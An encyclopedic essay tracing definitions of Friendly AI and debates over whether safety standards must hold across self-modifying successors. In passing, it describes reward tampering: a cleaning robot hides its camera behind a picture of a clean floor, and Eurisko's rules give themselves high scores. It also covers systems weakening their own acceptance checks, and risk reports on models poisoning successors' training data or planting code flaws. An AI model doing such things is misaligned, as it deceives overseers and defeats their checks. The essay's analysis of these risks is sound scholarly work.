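# Friendly AI: its definitions, and whether safety requirements must cover self-modifying systems

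## What Friendly AI and self-modification mean

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on humanity are good by design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, introduced the term in 2001. He was thinking of machines that could improve their own design and so become far more capable than the people who built them. Writers who have taken up the idea disagree about how good the effects must be. They also disagree about whether a safety requirement must hold for every later version of a system that changes itself or only for the system as its makers built it. Most researchers now discuss these matters under the name AI alignment.

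### The term and what replaced it

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In September 2000 he set aside a manuscript, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to write what he expected to be a short companion paper. By April 2001, when he posted *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) to a mailing list, the companion was more than twice as long as the rest of the manuscript. The finished book, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), came out that June.

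Yudkowsky chose the word "friendly" to describe behaviour without specifying the mechanism behind it. Any set of external behaviours that a human would call friendly could qualify, and an AI did not have to copy the human instinct for friendship. He used "Friendly AI" to mean the field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, or an AI that is Friendly at present. An AI can fit one of the last two senses without fitting the other, because a careful design can fail, and an AI can behave well today for reasons that its makers neither planned nor understand.

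"Friendly" with a capital F is a technical term. According to LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of the early discussion took place, a Friendly AI need not be personable, compassionate or even sentient. An Unfriendly AI need not be hostile, since it could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing something else. Contributors to the entry also argued over why the definition should mention design. One of them imagined an AI that flips a fair coin, destroys humanity on heads, and on tails solves a mathematical conjecture and then destroys itself. If the coin lands tails, the AI has done only good, yet nobody should have switched it on. Vladimir Nesov, who had defended a simpler wording about positive effects, replied that one judges a system by what one expects of it beforehand, which concedes most of the case for mentioning design.

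MIRI switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" in late 2014. A participant in the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* reported that drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used the old term on 23 October and had adopted the new one by 20 November. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), published that December, describes an aligned system as a smarter-than-human system "that reliably pursues beneficial goals". It is unclear who thought of the word. The same discussion includes a recollection that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested it to MIRI, and a report that Russell denied coining it when asked. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, listed "Friendly AI" among the other names for the same research field. The new term spread slowly. The chronology in *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* includes the researcher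 Paul Christiano's use of it in 2016, a newsletter and a dedicated forum in 2018, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* in 2020.

The meaning of "alignment" has since moved away from that of "Friendly AI". *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay on the history of the word, attributes the change to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Once these became products, many researchers used "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what its user intends. The essay calls this intent alignment and distinguishes it from value alignment, in which the AI acts in accordance with a person's values. A model with perfect intent alignment would carry out a malicious user's plan, so it could be aligned in this sense without being Friendly. "AI safety" is a broader term still. According to *Alignment and safety part one*, its adoption around 2015 expanded the field to include problems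 such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

### The intelligence explosion and its vocabulary

The worry about machines that improve themselves is older than any of these names. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

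Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable, but Yudkowsky, who later devoted a long paper to the argument, noted that many people have since questioned it. The premises establish that one improvement can lead to another, but not how large the later improvements will be. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent more capable than the original, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. Capability would keep rising, but it would level off about 21 per cent above the starting point. An explosion needs gains that hold steady or grow from one round to the next. Whether they would is an empirical question that the definition of an ultraintelligent machine cannot settle.

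Recursive self-improvement is the process in Good's argument in which each version of an AI helps make a more capable successor. That successor can be an edited version of the same system or a new system that it built. Yudkowsky uses the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to start with modest abilities and improve through this process.

Such a process might reach superintelligence. MIRI quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of it as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". By this definition, a program can beat all humans at chess or at proving theorems without being superintelligent.

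Takeoff is an AI's rise from roughly human ability, or less, to superintelligence. A hard takeoff takes hours or weeks, so people have little chance to notice and correct a fault. A soft takeoff takes years, with many intermediate versions that people can use, test and withdraw.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which an agent tries to maximise. A program that chooses routes for delivery vans might count each minute of delay as −1 and each accident as −1,000. A route with a ten-minute delay and a 1 per cent risk of an accident scores −20 on average. A route with a fifteen-minute delay and a 0.1 per cent risk scores −16, so the program picks it. Noise in residential streets has no number, so the program ignores it. Russell was warning about such omissions when he wrote, in a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reproduced, that a utility function "may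 not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". Developers do not write utility functions into language models. Training shapes whatever goals the models have, and arguments that assume a utility function treat it as an idealisation.

### Degrees of self-modification

Self-modification means that a system changes its own code, weights, goals or learning procedure. Self-modifying systems differ greatly in how much of themselves they can change.

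- A system may tune a parameter. Yudkowsky describes a thermostat program that looks up a stored target temperature of 73 degrees Fahrenheit. The program, or another program, can easily change that number. If the programmer has instead written the switching points of 72 and 74 directly into the code, the number 73 may appear nowhere, and changing the target means changing the code.
- It may edit the software around a fixed model. A coding agent built on a language model can rewrite its own instructions, tools and notes while the model underneath stays exactly as it was.
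- It may retrain its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts and that determine what the network does. In Meta's work on self-rewarding language models, a model grades its own answers and then trains on the grades.
- It may design a successor. AI now does part of this work at the companies that build it. Anthropic reported that as of May 2026 its model Claude generated more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebases, and that reviewing this code had become a bottleneck.
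- It may change its goals, or the rule by which it accepts changes. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, consisted almost entirely of rules of thumb that could alter one another, including the rules that did the altering. Some piece of the program would "cheat", as Yudkowsky puts it, and assign itself a high value.

The last case differs in kind from the others. A system that accepts a change only after it passes 95 tests out of 100 has a safeguard against bad changes. If the system can lower that requirement to 50, every later change has to pass only 50 tests, and the safeguard is gone even though no single change looked dramatic. How much harm follows depends on what the system can do. Eurisko, for example, could rewrite its own standards but posed no threat to anyone.

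Retraining a neural network is also hard to separate from changing its goals. A language model's goals are not stored separately, as a thermostat's target temperature is, so developers cannot lock them while retraining the rest. A round of training meant to make the model better at programming may therefore also change its goals.

When people say that a system "rewrites itself", they may mean any of these. Yudkowsky meant all of them in 2001, when he asked designers to plan for an AI that understands its own goal system and can manipulate it at will. People who discuss self-improving AI today mostly mean agents that edit the software around a model, and models that help to train or design the next one. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes the companies' plan for superintelligence as putting AI in charge of building smarter AI, which then builds even smarter AI. "Rewrites itself" describes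 that plan only loosely, because the old model may keep running unchanged beside its successor, and the successor may work in a completely different way.

### Machine ethics and Friendly AI

Machine ethics is the study of how artificial agents should behave, and its practitioners have mostly applied it to systems of limited power. LessWrong's entry once used self-modification to separate machine ethics from Friendly AI. Machine ethics covered safety protocols for narrow AIs and for weak forms of artificial general intelligence (AI that can work across most fields) that do not modify themselves, while Friendly AI dealt with superintelligence. A plausible reason for this division is that when a system is weak and cannot change, people test the same version that will run, and they can switch it off if the tests missed something.

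Editors later softened the line by inserting "arguably" before the claim about weak general systems and adding that some people see serious safety risks even in human-level AI. The line combines power and self-modification, which need not go together. Eurisko was weak but modified itself, while a superintelligence with frozen weights would be powerful without modifying itself. Yudkowsky's 2001 definition covered any AI able to make real-world plans, a much lower threshold than superintelligence. Today's leading language models fit neither side of the line well, because their weights usually stay fixed while people use them, yet they increasingly help make their successors.

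### Two separate questions

Defining Friendly AI raises two questions. The first is what effects or goals make an AI friendly. The second is which systems, and which of their future versions, must meet that standard. Definitions often answer only one. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, calls an AI Friendly if its actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity", but this leaves open whether the AI must remain beneficial after it redesigns itself. Other definitions include stability under self-improvement in the meaning of "Friendly". They answer both questions at once, which can obscure the difference between them.

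LessWrong's entry defines a "Proto-Friendly AI" as one that is dangerous now but is on a course of self-modification that will eventually make it Friendly. Most of the dispute over scope concerns the opposite case, an AI that meets the standard when its makers release it but later changes itself into one that does not.

Suppose a city installs an AI to run its traffic lights, and the AI retrains itself every night on the day's traffic. A city council member counts the AI as friendly if it reduces road deaths, which is a modest standard. She can require this only of the version the city installs, which engineers can test before installation. She can also require it of every version the nightly training will ever produce, including one that has become able to redesign the whole road network. The engineers would then need some assurance about versions that do not exist yet. She would face the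 same choice of scope if she instead required the AI to run the streets as residents would want if they knew more and thought better, a local form of the proposal that Yudkowsky later called coherent extrapolated volition. The new standard would change what the engineers must measure, but whether they could measure it just once, before installation, would still depend on the scope she chose.

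## Minimal definitions: benefit on balance, low risk, survival

The least demanding definitions of Friendly AI concern only what happens to people. They do not specify the AI's goals, how it works or which theory of ethics is right. The three main standards of this kind are that the AI benefits people on the whole, that it carries little risk, and that humanity survives it. They run roughly from most to least demanding, though an AI can meet a stricter standard and still fail a looser one.

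### Benefit on balance

The Singularity Institute's 2001 definition, in *What is Friendly AI?*, requires actions to be beneficial "on the whole", so it allows some harm. A medical AI that saves 10,000 lives a year and causes 50 deaths through wrong diagnoses could qualify. But the definition doesn't specify how to weigh gains to some people against losses to others. Suppose an AI doubles the incomes of nine people in ten and leaves the tenth destitute. People who agree on every fact about this AI may still disagree about whether it is beneficial on the whole.

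*FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the subject posted for comment, defined a Friendly AI as one that "benefits humanity". One reader complained that this explained no more than "friendly" did, and could not think of anything that would benefit all of humanity. Another reader suggested eliminating acne. The author replied that a short answer could not explain all of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, "especially since we haven't solved it yet".

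The definition also lacks a point of comparison. Yudkowsky wrote a story about an AI that improves the world on balance but leaves out something people value, perhaps their attachment to the partners they already have. He later remarked that he would probably press a button to replace the present world with the story's, because people are dying now and the swap would allow more time to work on a better AI. A commenter who quoted the remark added that this does not make the story's AI "Friendly". Although the AI improves on the present world, it is a failure compared with what a better design would have done.

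LessWrong's entry mentions AIs that do good or harm depending only on how their operators use them. A program that answers chemistry questions might benefit people when a hospital uses it and harm them when a poisoner does, so anyone who applies the 2001 definition to it has to judge its users as well.

### Low risk

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) describes Friendly AI as "AI systems designed to be of low risk". The paper is about oracle AIs, which act on the world only by answering questions. The word "designed" excludes systems that are harmless by accident. But the definition does not require any benefit, and an AI can be low-risk because it does nothing. Yudkowsky has made this objection using the example of a sponge, which is extremely safe but does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI six months later.

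In another respect, low risk is a stricter requirement than benefit on balance. Suppose an AI had a 90 per cent chance of ending all disease and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who valued the cure highly enough could consider it beneficial on balance, even though it is clearly not low-risk.

Chris Hallquist's post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012) accused writers on the subject of sliding between broad and narrow definitions. In a comment on the post, Armstrong said he had chosen "low risk" because he thought the challenge was to get a superintelligent AI that people survive, and that "all the nice stuff is easy to add on after that".

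### Survival

Armstrong's remark is a prediction about where the difficulty lies, and it has some merit. A superintelligence that people survive has to pursue its own goals while leaving intact the air, the food supply and everything else that human life depends on. Whoever can build that much restraint into an AI has probably solved problems that would also come up in making it helpful. But the prediction could fail if people achieved survival by crude means. An AI that switches itself off whenever its actions would affect a human being is survivable, but building it would teach its makers little about how to make an AI do good.

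Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) made human survival a formal threshold. It concerns "prepotent" AI, meaning roughly AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. They call such a system misaligned if its deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. By this definition, a prepotent AI that confined a few thousand people to a reserve but kept them alive and well would not count as misaligned. Critch and Krueger accept that a different threshold might make sense in work less focused on survival. They also suggest that humanity may not survive prepotent AI by default, in which case the categories between "good" and "fatal" would matter little in practice. This resembles Armstrong's view that survival is the hard part.

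In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than one billion people, if it could carry out a "pivotal" engineering task. A pivotal task is one large enough to prevent other people from building an AI that destroys the world. He also wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

Taken literally, the threshold has odd results. An AI with a 49 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people passes, although the expected number of deaths is about four billion. An AI with a 60 per cent chance of killing 1.1 billion people, and no chance of killing more, fails, although the expected number is only 660 million. Yudkowsky was probably not offering an exact rule. He thought that nearly all the difficulty was in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty, and that anyone who managed this could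 get it below 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. If so, it hardly matters where the line falls between near-certainty and 5 per cent. The threshold is still far below anything the 2001 definition would call beneficial. Yudkowsky gave it to rebut the idea that he considered alignment difficult only because he demanded perfection, and did not present it as a good result.

### The case for a thin definition

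A thin definition lets people state an aim before they know how to achieve it. In the discussion under Hallquist's post, one commenter compared Friendly AI to quicksort, a particular method of sorting a list. A customer who has never heard of quicksort can still ask for a program that sorts a list and check the result. People may likewise be able to ask for Friendly AI without specifying a method. *What is Friendly AI?* recommended that an AI treat its goals as probably rather than certainly right, so that it would accept corrections, but an AI that did good by some other means would still meet the article's definition. This has proved useful because developers now train neural networks instead of programming goal systems by hand, and they can keep the aim while discarding much of the 2001 design.

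But the same commenter pointed out that a clear statement of what Friendly AI should achieve is no evidence that anyone can build it. A general solution to the halting problem can also be defined exactly. It would determine, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such solution exists.

Thin definitions also suit people who disagree about ethics. A utilitarian who wants to maximise happiness and a Catholic who believes that some acts are always wrong will want an AI to do different things, but both can require that it not exterminate humanity. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, thought that the purpose of the term "Friendly AI" was to get people to agree that it was a good thing before they knew what it meant. His complaint applies much better to "beneficial" than to survival, which is a definite goal, because people who agree that AI should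 benefit humanity may still want incompatible things.

An AI can also fail these standards, which would mean little if every AI passed. A traffic system that increases road deaths and has no other significant effect is not beneficial. Survival is harder to test because a failure would leave nobody to record it, so people have to predict whether an AI will meet that standard. An AI that has done no harm so far may have been lucky.

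### Outcome and expectation

In 2009, LessWrong's wiki defined a Friendly AI as one that has "a positive rather than negative effect on humanity". A contributor called Anonym objected that an AI would meet this definition if its effect was good, even if the effect could easily have been bad. Another editor agreed to change the page, but Vladimir Nesov restored the old wording, commenting that the impossibility of succeeding by luck was a conclusion to reach later and did not belong in the definition. In May 2010, Anonym replied with the example of a coin-flipping AI that destroys humanity on heads and solves a mathematical conjecture on tails.

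Suppose the solved conjecture is worth 1 and the destruction of humanity is worth −1,000,000. Someone who judges by the outcome waits for the coin to land. On tails the score is 1, and the AI counts as Friendly. Someone who judges by expectation multiplies each value by its probability before the flip:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1,000,000) = −499,999.5

The AI is therefore unacceptable whichever way the coin lands. With a fair coin, the expectation is negative whenever the loss of humanity is worse than the proof is good, so the particular values hardly matter. If the coin is biased and destroys humanity with probability *p*, the expectation is positive only when *p* is less than *b*/(*b* + *L*), where *b* is the benefit and *L* is the size of the loss. With the values above, that threshold is about one in a million.

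Nesov replied that Anonym had described several systems. In his view, the AI before the flip is bad on balance, the AI that has decided after the flip to do good is good, and the one that has decided to do evil is bad. He argued that what will actually happen is not a property of the earlier AI, so nobody can use it to classify that AI. He added that solving a conjecture was far from the best thing an AI could do with the world. Anonym answered that this was the original objection, since a positive effect cannot be the whole definition if people judge by what they expect. Nesov called the wording a simplification and invited a better one, as long as it got the point across as easily.

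By the end, both judged the AI by its expected outcomes. They still disagreed about how much of this an opening sentence should contain, and a later version of the entry continued to define Friendly AI by the "good, beneficial outcomes" it produces. Anonym was right about the substance, because the label is meant to help people decide whether to switch an AI on, before anyone can know the outcome.

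Judging an AI by its expected outcome has another problem, which is that the verdict depends on what the judge knows. Suppose the AI reads the result of its "flip" from a number already fixed in its code. An engineer who has read the code knows whether humanity will survive, while one who hasn't can only put the chance at one half. Both may reason correctly and still reach opposite verdicts on the same AI. Two definitions address part of this problem. The 2012 definition requires that people design the system for low risk, and Yudkowsky's 2022 threshold requires a justified belief that the AI will not kill everyone, whatever method produced it.

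### How long the standard must hold

Nesov's answer also implies that a judgment of an AI must specify a time, since the same machine is bad before the flip and may be good after it. A self-modifying AI can also change from good to bad. "Low risk" might mean that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in its present form, or that neither it nor anything it turns into is likely to cause one.

The two readings can give very different figures. If each version of an AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 successive versions does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Every version might pass a test for low risk that the whole series fails badly. If the risk instead halves with each version, starting from 1 per cent, the total stays below 2 per cent however long the series runs. A low risk for the first version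 therefore doesn't show that the whole series is low-risk, because the total also depends on how the risk changes from one version to the next.

Developers who call their models low-risk usually mean particular models on a particular date. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models deployed as of summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic argued that the assessment also applied to some future models, those within a specified scope, though not to every version that could follow.

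Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with a coverage date of 15 July, lists as one limitation that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

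Even assessing one version of a model requires some attention to later versions. Anthropic's report discusses whether a current model could poison the training data of future models, or plant hidden flaws in code to help them. The harm would come through a successor, but it counts as part of the risk of the model that did the tampering. It is less clear who should be held responsible if a model helps build a successor in good faith and the successor turns out to be dangerous. The survival definition leaves the same question open. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that any scientific claim that a system will not "bring about" unsurvivable conditions needs a definition of "bring about". If an AI builds a successor, and that successor builds another that kills everyone, one person may say that deploying the original brought this about, while another may blame the people who approved the later versions.

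*FAI FAQ draft* gives, as one more specific meaning of the term, an AI that "continues to benefit humanity during and after an intelligence explosion". This definition specifies the time span but adds nothing about goals or design, and is otherwise as minimal as the 2001 definition. It is much harder to satisfy, because to show that an AI met it, engineers would need evidence about systems far more capable than any they could test beforehand.

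## Broader definitions: stable goals and humanity's extrapolated wishes

Broader definitions of Friendly AI describe the AI's goals as well as its effects, because engineers cannot observe how an unbuilt machine will affect people but may be able to decide what it will try to do. Some definitions require only that people chose the goals. Others require the goals to survive self-modification, and the most demanding require them to come from what humanity would want on reflection.

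### Chosen motivations

In 2008 Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean "an AI created with specified motivations", which Hallquist quoted in his post on the term. This definition excludes an AI that is harmless by luck. Taken strictly, it also excludes today's language models, whose goals nobody specifies directly.

The phrase does not specify which motivations count. A company that wanted as many paperclips as possible would satisfy it by building a superintelligence with exactly the same goal. Yudkowsky plainly did not mean this, since the same passage refers to building a "nice AI". Hallquist pointed out that part of the problem is making sure people give an AI the motivations they really want it to have.

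### A stable, desirable utility function

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and Anna Salamon defined Friendly AI as "an AI with a stable, desirable utility function". A traffic system that scores only vehicles per hour could have a stable utility function that nobody should want. One that gives proper weight to road deaths, but drops them from its score after retraining, starts with a desirable function and loses it. The definition excludes both systems, so it implies that safety requirements must cover self-modification as well as the initial choice of goals.

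*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* also distinguishes a utility function, which assigns value to states of the world, from a reward signal, which an agent may take over and set to its maximum. A cleaning robot that earns a point whenever its camera shows a clean floor can cover the camera with a picture of a clean floor. If its utility function concerns the floor itself, it gains nothing by doing this.

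Commenters on Hallquist's post disagreed about whether having a utility function distinguishes some systems from others. One argued that every agent whose behaviour a computer can calculate has one, because someone can run a model of the agent to see which action it chooses, then assign that action a value of 1 and every other action 0. Another replied that a number assigned after the choice cannot have guided it, just as sticking a hamburger on a car does not make the car hamburger-based. The reply is right for the purpose of defining Friendly AI, because an AI that exterminated humanity would also score 1 on a function written afterwards to fit whatever it did.

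Stable goals can do harm if the original values are bad. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagine that the ancient Greeks had built superintelligent machines with Greek values as their final goal. The machines would have preserved slavery. Muehlhauser and Bostrom suggest giving machines a method for working out what people would value if they were wiser and knew more. The method could then stay fixed while its conclusions changed. Whether anyone can prove that either kind of goal survives when a system rewrites itself is a separate, technical question.

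*FAI FAQ draft*, which Muehlhauser wrote in 2011, gave two definitions in one short entry. The first required benefit through an intelligence explosion but did not specify the AI's goals. The second was the institute's own design, in which humanity's coherent extrapolated volition sets all the goals, the AI reliably preserves them as it improves itself, and the whole is rigorous enough for mathematical proof.

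### The "actual definition" of 2001

Yudkowsky first tried to say where the goals should come from in *Creating Friendly AI*, under the heading "The Actual Definition of Friendliness". He described a human being as three layers. The "panhuman" layer is the complex mental machinery that at least 99 per cent of people without neurological disorders share. The "Gaussian" layer is how much of each ability or emotion a person has, which usually follows a bell curve. The "personality" layer is beliefs, ideas and everything else particular to one person.

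The AI would learn its first moral principles from its programmers. It would then examine where each principle came from and discard any that it could trace to an arbitrary cause or that justified only itself. Yudkowsky called this renormalisation. By the end, the AI's principles should rest on the panhuman and Gaussian layers and use nothing from the programmer's personality, a condition he called programmer independence. If a socialist and a libertarian each built an AI this way, the two AIs should arrive at the same principles.

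Yudkowsky proposed combining everyone's preferences to get from individuals' wishes to humanity's. Selfish preferences would largely cancel, because each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each give their own welfare a weight of 10 and the others' a weight of 1. The weights add up to 12 for each person, so three selfish people produce an impartial total. But a shared prejudice does not cancel. If Ann and Ben each give Cal's welfare a weight of −5 instead, Cal's total falls to 0 while theirs stay at 12.

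Yudkowsky left the most basic questions of fairness to a majority. He argued that if one child wants a whole candy bar and another wants to split it evenly, the fair share is half, and it would be unfair to give the first child three-quarters as a compromise. Similarly, if 95 per cent of humanity agrees that equal shares are fair, they remain fair even if the other 5 per cent each want the whole solar system. This protects Cal only if most people are fair-minded about him.

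Ideally every AI that followed the process would reach a single answer. Yudkowsky was willing to accept less, provided that the result passed three tests:

- *Definitional feasibility.* The process must settle at least those questions on which human intuitions already agree. He guessed that 95 per cent of people or more would call it unfriendly to exterminate humanity in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics.
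- *Navigational feasibility.* The solution must be at least as good as any that a living human would develop, or a human whose mind had moved to a computer and improved itself to superintelligence. Any doubt about this must be small beside the risk of disaster from other causes, such as war with molecular machines or an unfriendly AI.
- *Normative political feasibility.* Whatever the process leaves open must matter very little to any individual compared with what everyone gains, or else be too unpredictable to fight over. If everyone gained a thousand years of healthy life and the open questions were worth a week either way, the solution would pass.

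The test of navigational feasibility accepts a riskier AI when the rest of the world looks more dangerous, so it sets no fixed level of safety.

### How CEV changed the definition

Three years later Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, started from what people want instead of from the layers of their minds. His example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A. His "volition" is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity, and changes people in four ways before asking what they want:

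- They know more, so they no longer act on mistakes like Fred's.
- They think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. As the AI extrapolates Fred with less hatred, the wish to kill disappears.
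- They have "grown up farther together". People form their values in company, so the AI has to model how they would influence one another.

The AI then looks for wishes that many of these extrapolated people share. Yudkowsky named three things that should make the AI cautious. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

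A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive can understand, that might justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not giving everyone more. Before finishing the paper, Yudkowsky began to worry that such rules would make the starting procedure too hard to replace, so he demoted them to suggestions for a later stage.

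He could do so because he intended CEV as an "initial dynamic", a procedure meant mainly to find out which procedure humanity wants. The answer might be a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all, and the system would then rewrite itself or shut down. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a failure the programmers might try another reasonable way of extrapolating, but he thought about three attempts should be the limit, because programmers who tried sixteen could pick the future they liked.

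Some readers asked why the AI should not grant each person's extrapolated wish separately. Yudkowsky answered that a collective procedure can later hand decisions to individuals, but a purely individual one could never change the rules for how individuals affect each other. He also gave the example of a six-month-old baby, who has no wish to become an adult. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's wishes might turn it into something other than an adult human.

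Under the 2001 definition, the AI was supposed to reason its way to what Yudkowsky called normative altruism. The main change in CEV is that the AI instead answers a factual question about what people would want, and altruism is only a likely answer. CEV also starts from whole people, including the beliefs and convictions that Yudkowsky had tried to leave out of the 2001 definition.

This makes CEV fairer to people's actual views, but removes the guarantee that the outcome will be kind. Yudkowsky described a case in which 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity is selfish and votes to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and called it "a real possibility". He refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because programmers who could impose good rights on humanity could impose bad ones too. The minority would have to rely on the Last Judge, or on programmers who refused to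 continue.

### Four systems under six definitions

Whether a machine counts as friendly depends on the definition. The table applies the definitions to the coin-flipping AI that destroys humanity on heads, an AI that can only answer questions from inside a sealed computer, an "AI Nanny", and a superintelligence guided by CEV. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the AI Nanny as a somewhat superhuman system that would watch over humanity and hold back dangerous technology, including stronger AI, until people understood it better.

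| Definition | Coin-flip AI | Boxed question-answerer | AI Nanny | CEV-guided superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits people on the whole | No before the flip; arguably yes after tails | Depends on who uses it | Probably, if its goals are right | Probably, unless people's extrapolated wishes are cruel |
| Low risk by design | No | Yes, if the box holds | Only if its goals are right | Only if someone can check it first |
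| Specified motivations | Yes | Only if its makers chose its goals | Yes | Yes, by way of a procedure |
| Stable, desirable utility function | No | Not if the box alone restrains it | Possibly, until something replaces it | Unclear, since it may replace its own goal |
| Benefits humanity during and after an intelligence explosion | No | Not by itself, since others can build an unboxed AI | Delays the explosion | Yes, if people's extrapolated wishes are good |
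| Carries out CEV | No | No | No | Yes |

The coin-flipping AI qualifies as an AI with specified motivations, because its makers chose exactly what it would do. The AI Nanny might save everyone and still not carry out CEV. A researcher who uses "Friendly" in the strictest sense can therefore truthfully say that the AI Nanny is not Friendly. A listener who takes the word to mean "beneficial" will think the researcher has called it harmful.

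### The charge of equivocation

Hallquist found this kind of inconsistency in two papers. *Thinking inside the box* defines Friendly AI as low-risk, but later claims that anyone who could design a friendly oracle could most likely design a friendly AI and would not need the oracle. The claim does not follow if "friendly" means low-risk, since an oracle may be low-risk only because it can do so little. It makes more sense if "friendly" means having a safe utility function. Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper seemed to treat nanny and oracle AIs as alternatives to Friendly AI, although their definition does not prevent either from having a stable, desirable utility function.

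Hallquist worried mainly that shifting between broad and narrow definitions "may end up taking the place of an argument". Almost everyone agrees that AI should benefit people. If "Friendly AI" refers both to that goal and to a research programme on utility functions and extrapolated wishes, readers who agree with the goal may think they have agreed to the programme too.

Muehlhauser replied that the AI Nanny might be "FAI-complete", meaning that its builders would have to solve every problem involved in full Friendly AI, and that it would therefore really be a Friendly AI. Another participant pointed out that this does not follow, since builders who could make an AI Nanny could probably also make a Friendly AI, but that would not make the Nanny itself a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser also said that his forthcoming article with Bostrom was too short to resolve the confusion. Armstrong answered that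 his paper had defined friendly AI as based on a utility function, by listing it among agents of that type. His answer confirms that the paper relied on two definitions.

A third commenter separated five questions that people had combined under the word "Friendly": whether the AI will have good consequences, to what extent it has a utility function, how to define humanity's utility function, how closely the AI's matches it, and whether the match will last. Under this breakdown, the Singularity Institute was predicting that an AI would have good consequences only if its makers got the other matters right. People can doubt that prediction and still want beneficial AI.

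In their article, Muehlhauser and Bostrom use "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose utility function encodes human values, and they argue that neither confinement nor high intelligence would make an AI safe. Their arguments give people a reason to care about an AI's goals but do not show that those goals must take the form of a utility function, so Hallquist's charge was fair.

### Undefined words and smiley faces

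Nine years earlier, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin had objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the institute's design advice depended on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. He thought that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs, and that a company could follow the advice exactly while defining "good" as profitable. He also noted that only a superintelligence could apply the 2001 definition, since the AI would have to know most human minds well enough to separate them into layers. Until an AI reached that level, its programmers would decide what it valued.

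In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) agreed that CEV had resolved the complaint about ambiguous words, but he still wanted to know what would motivate the AI while it was learning enough to extrapolate anyone's wishes. In his paper, Yudkowsky says that programmers can adjust the first version over several years and do not need to get it exactly right, but he does not say what that version should value in the meantime, so this part of Hibbard's objection stands. Hibbard's complaint that CEV assumes a "final" state of human history is weaker, because Yudkowsky wanted the system to leave options open wherever humanity had not yet decided.

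Hibbard proposed an AI that learns to recognise human happiness and works for it over the long term. Yudkowsky replied that an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard found this absurd because it assumed that a superintelligence would be worse than an ordinary person at telling a human being from a drawing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) grants that an AI which reduced happiness to a count of smileys would hardly seem intelligent, but argues that badly specified goals are a real problem because both people and machines tend to maximise the measure instead of what it was meant to measure.

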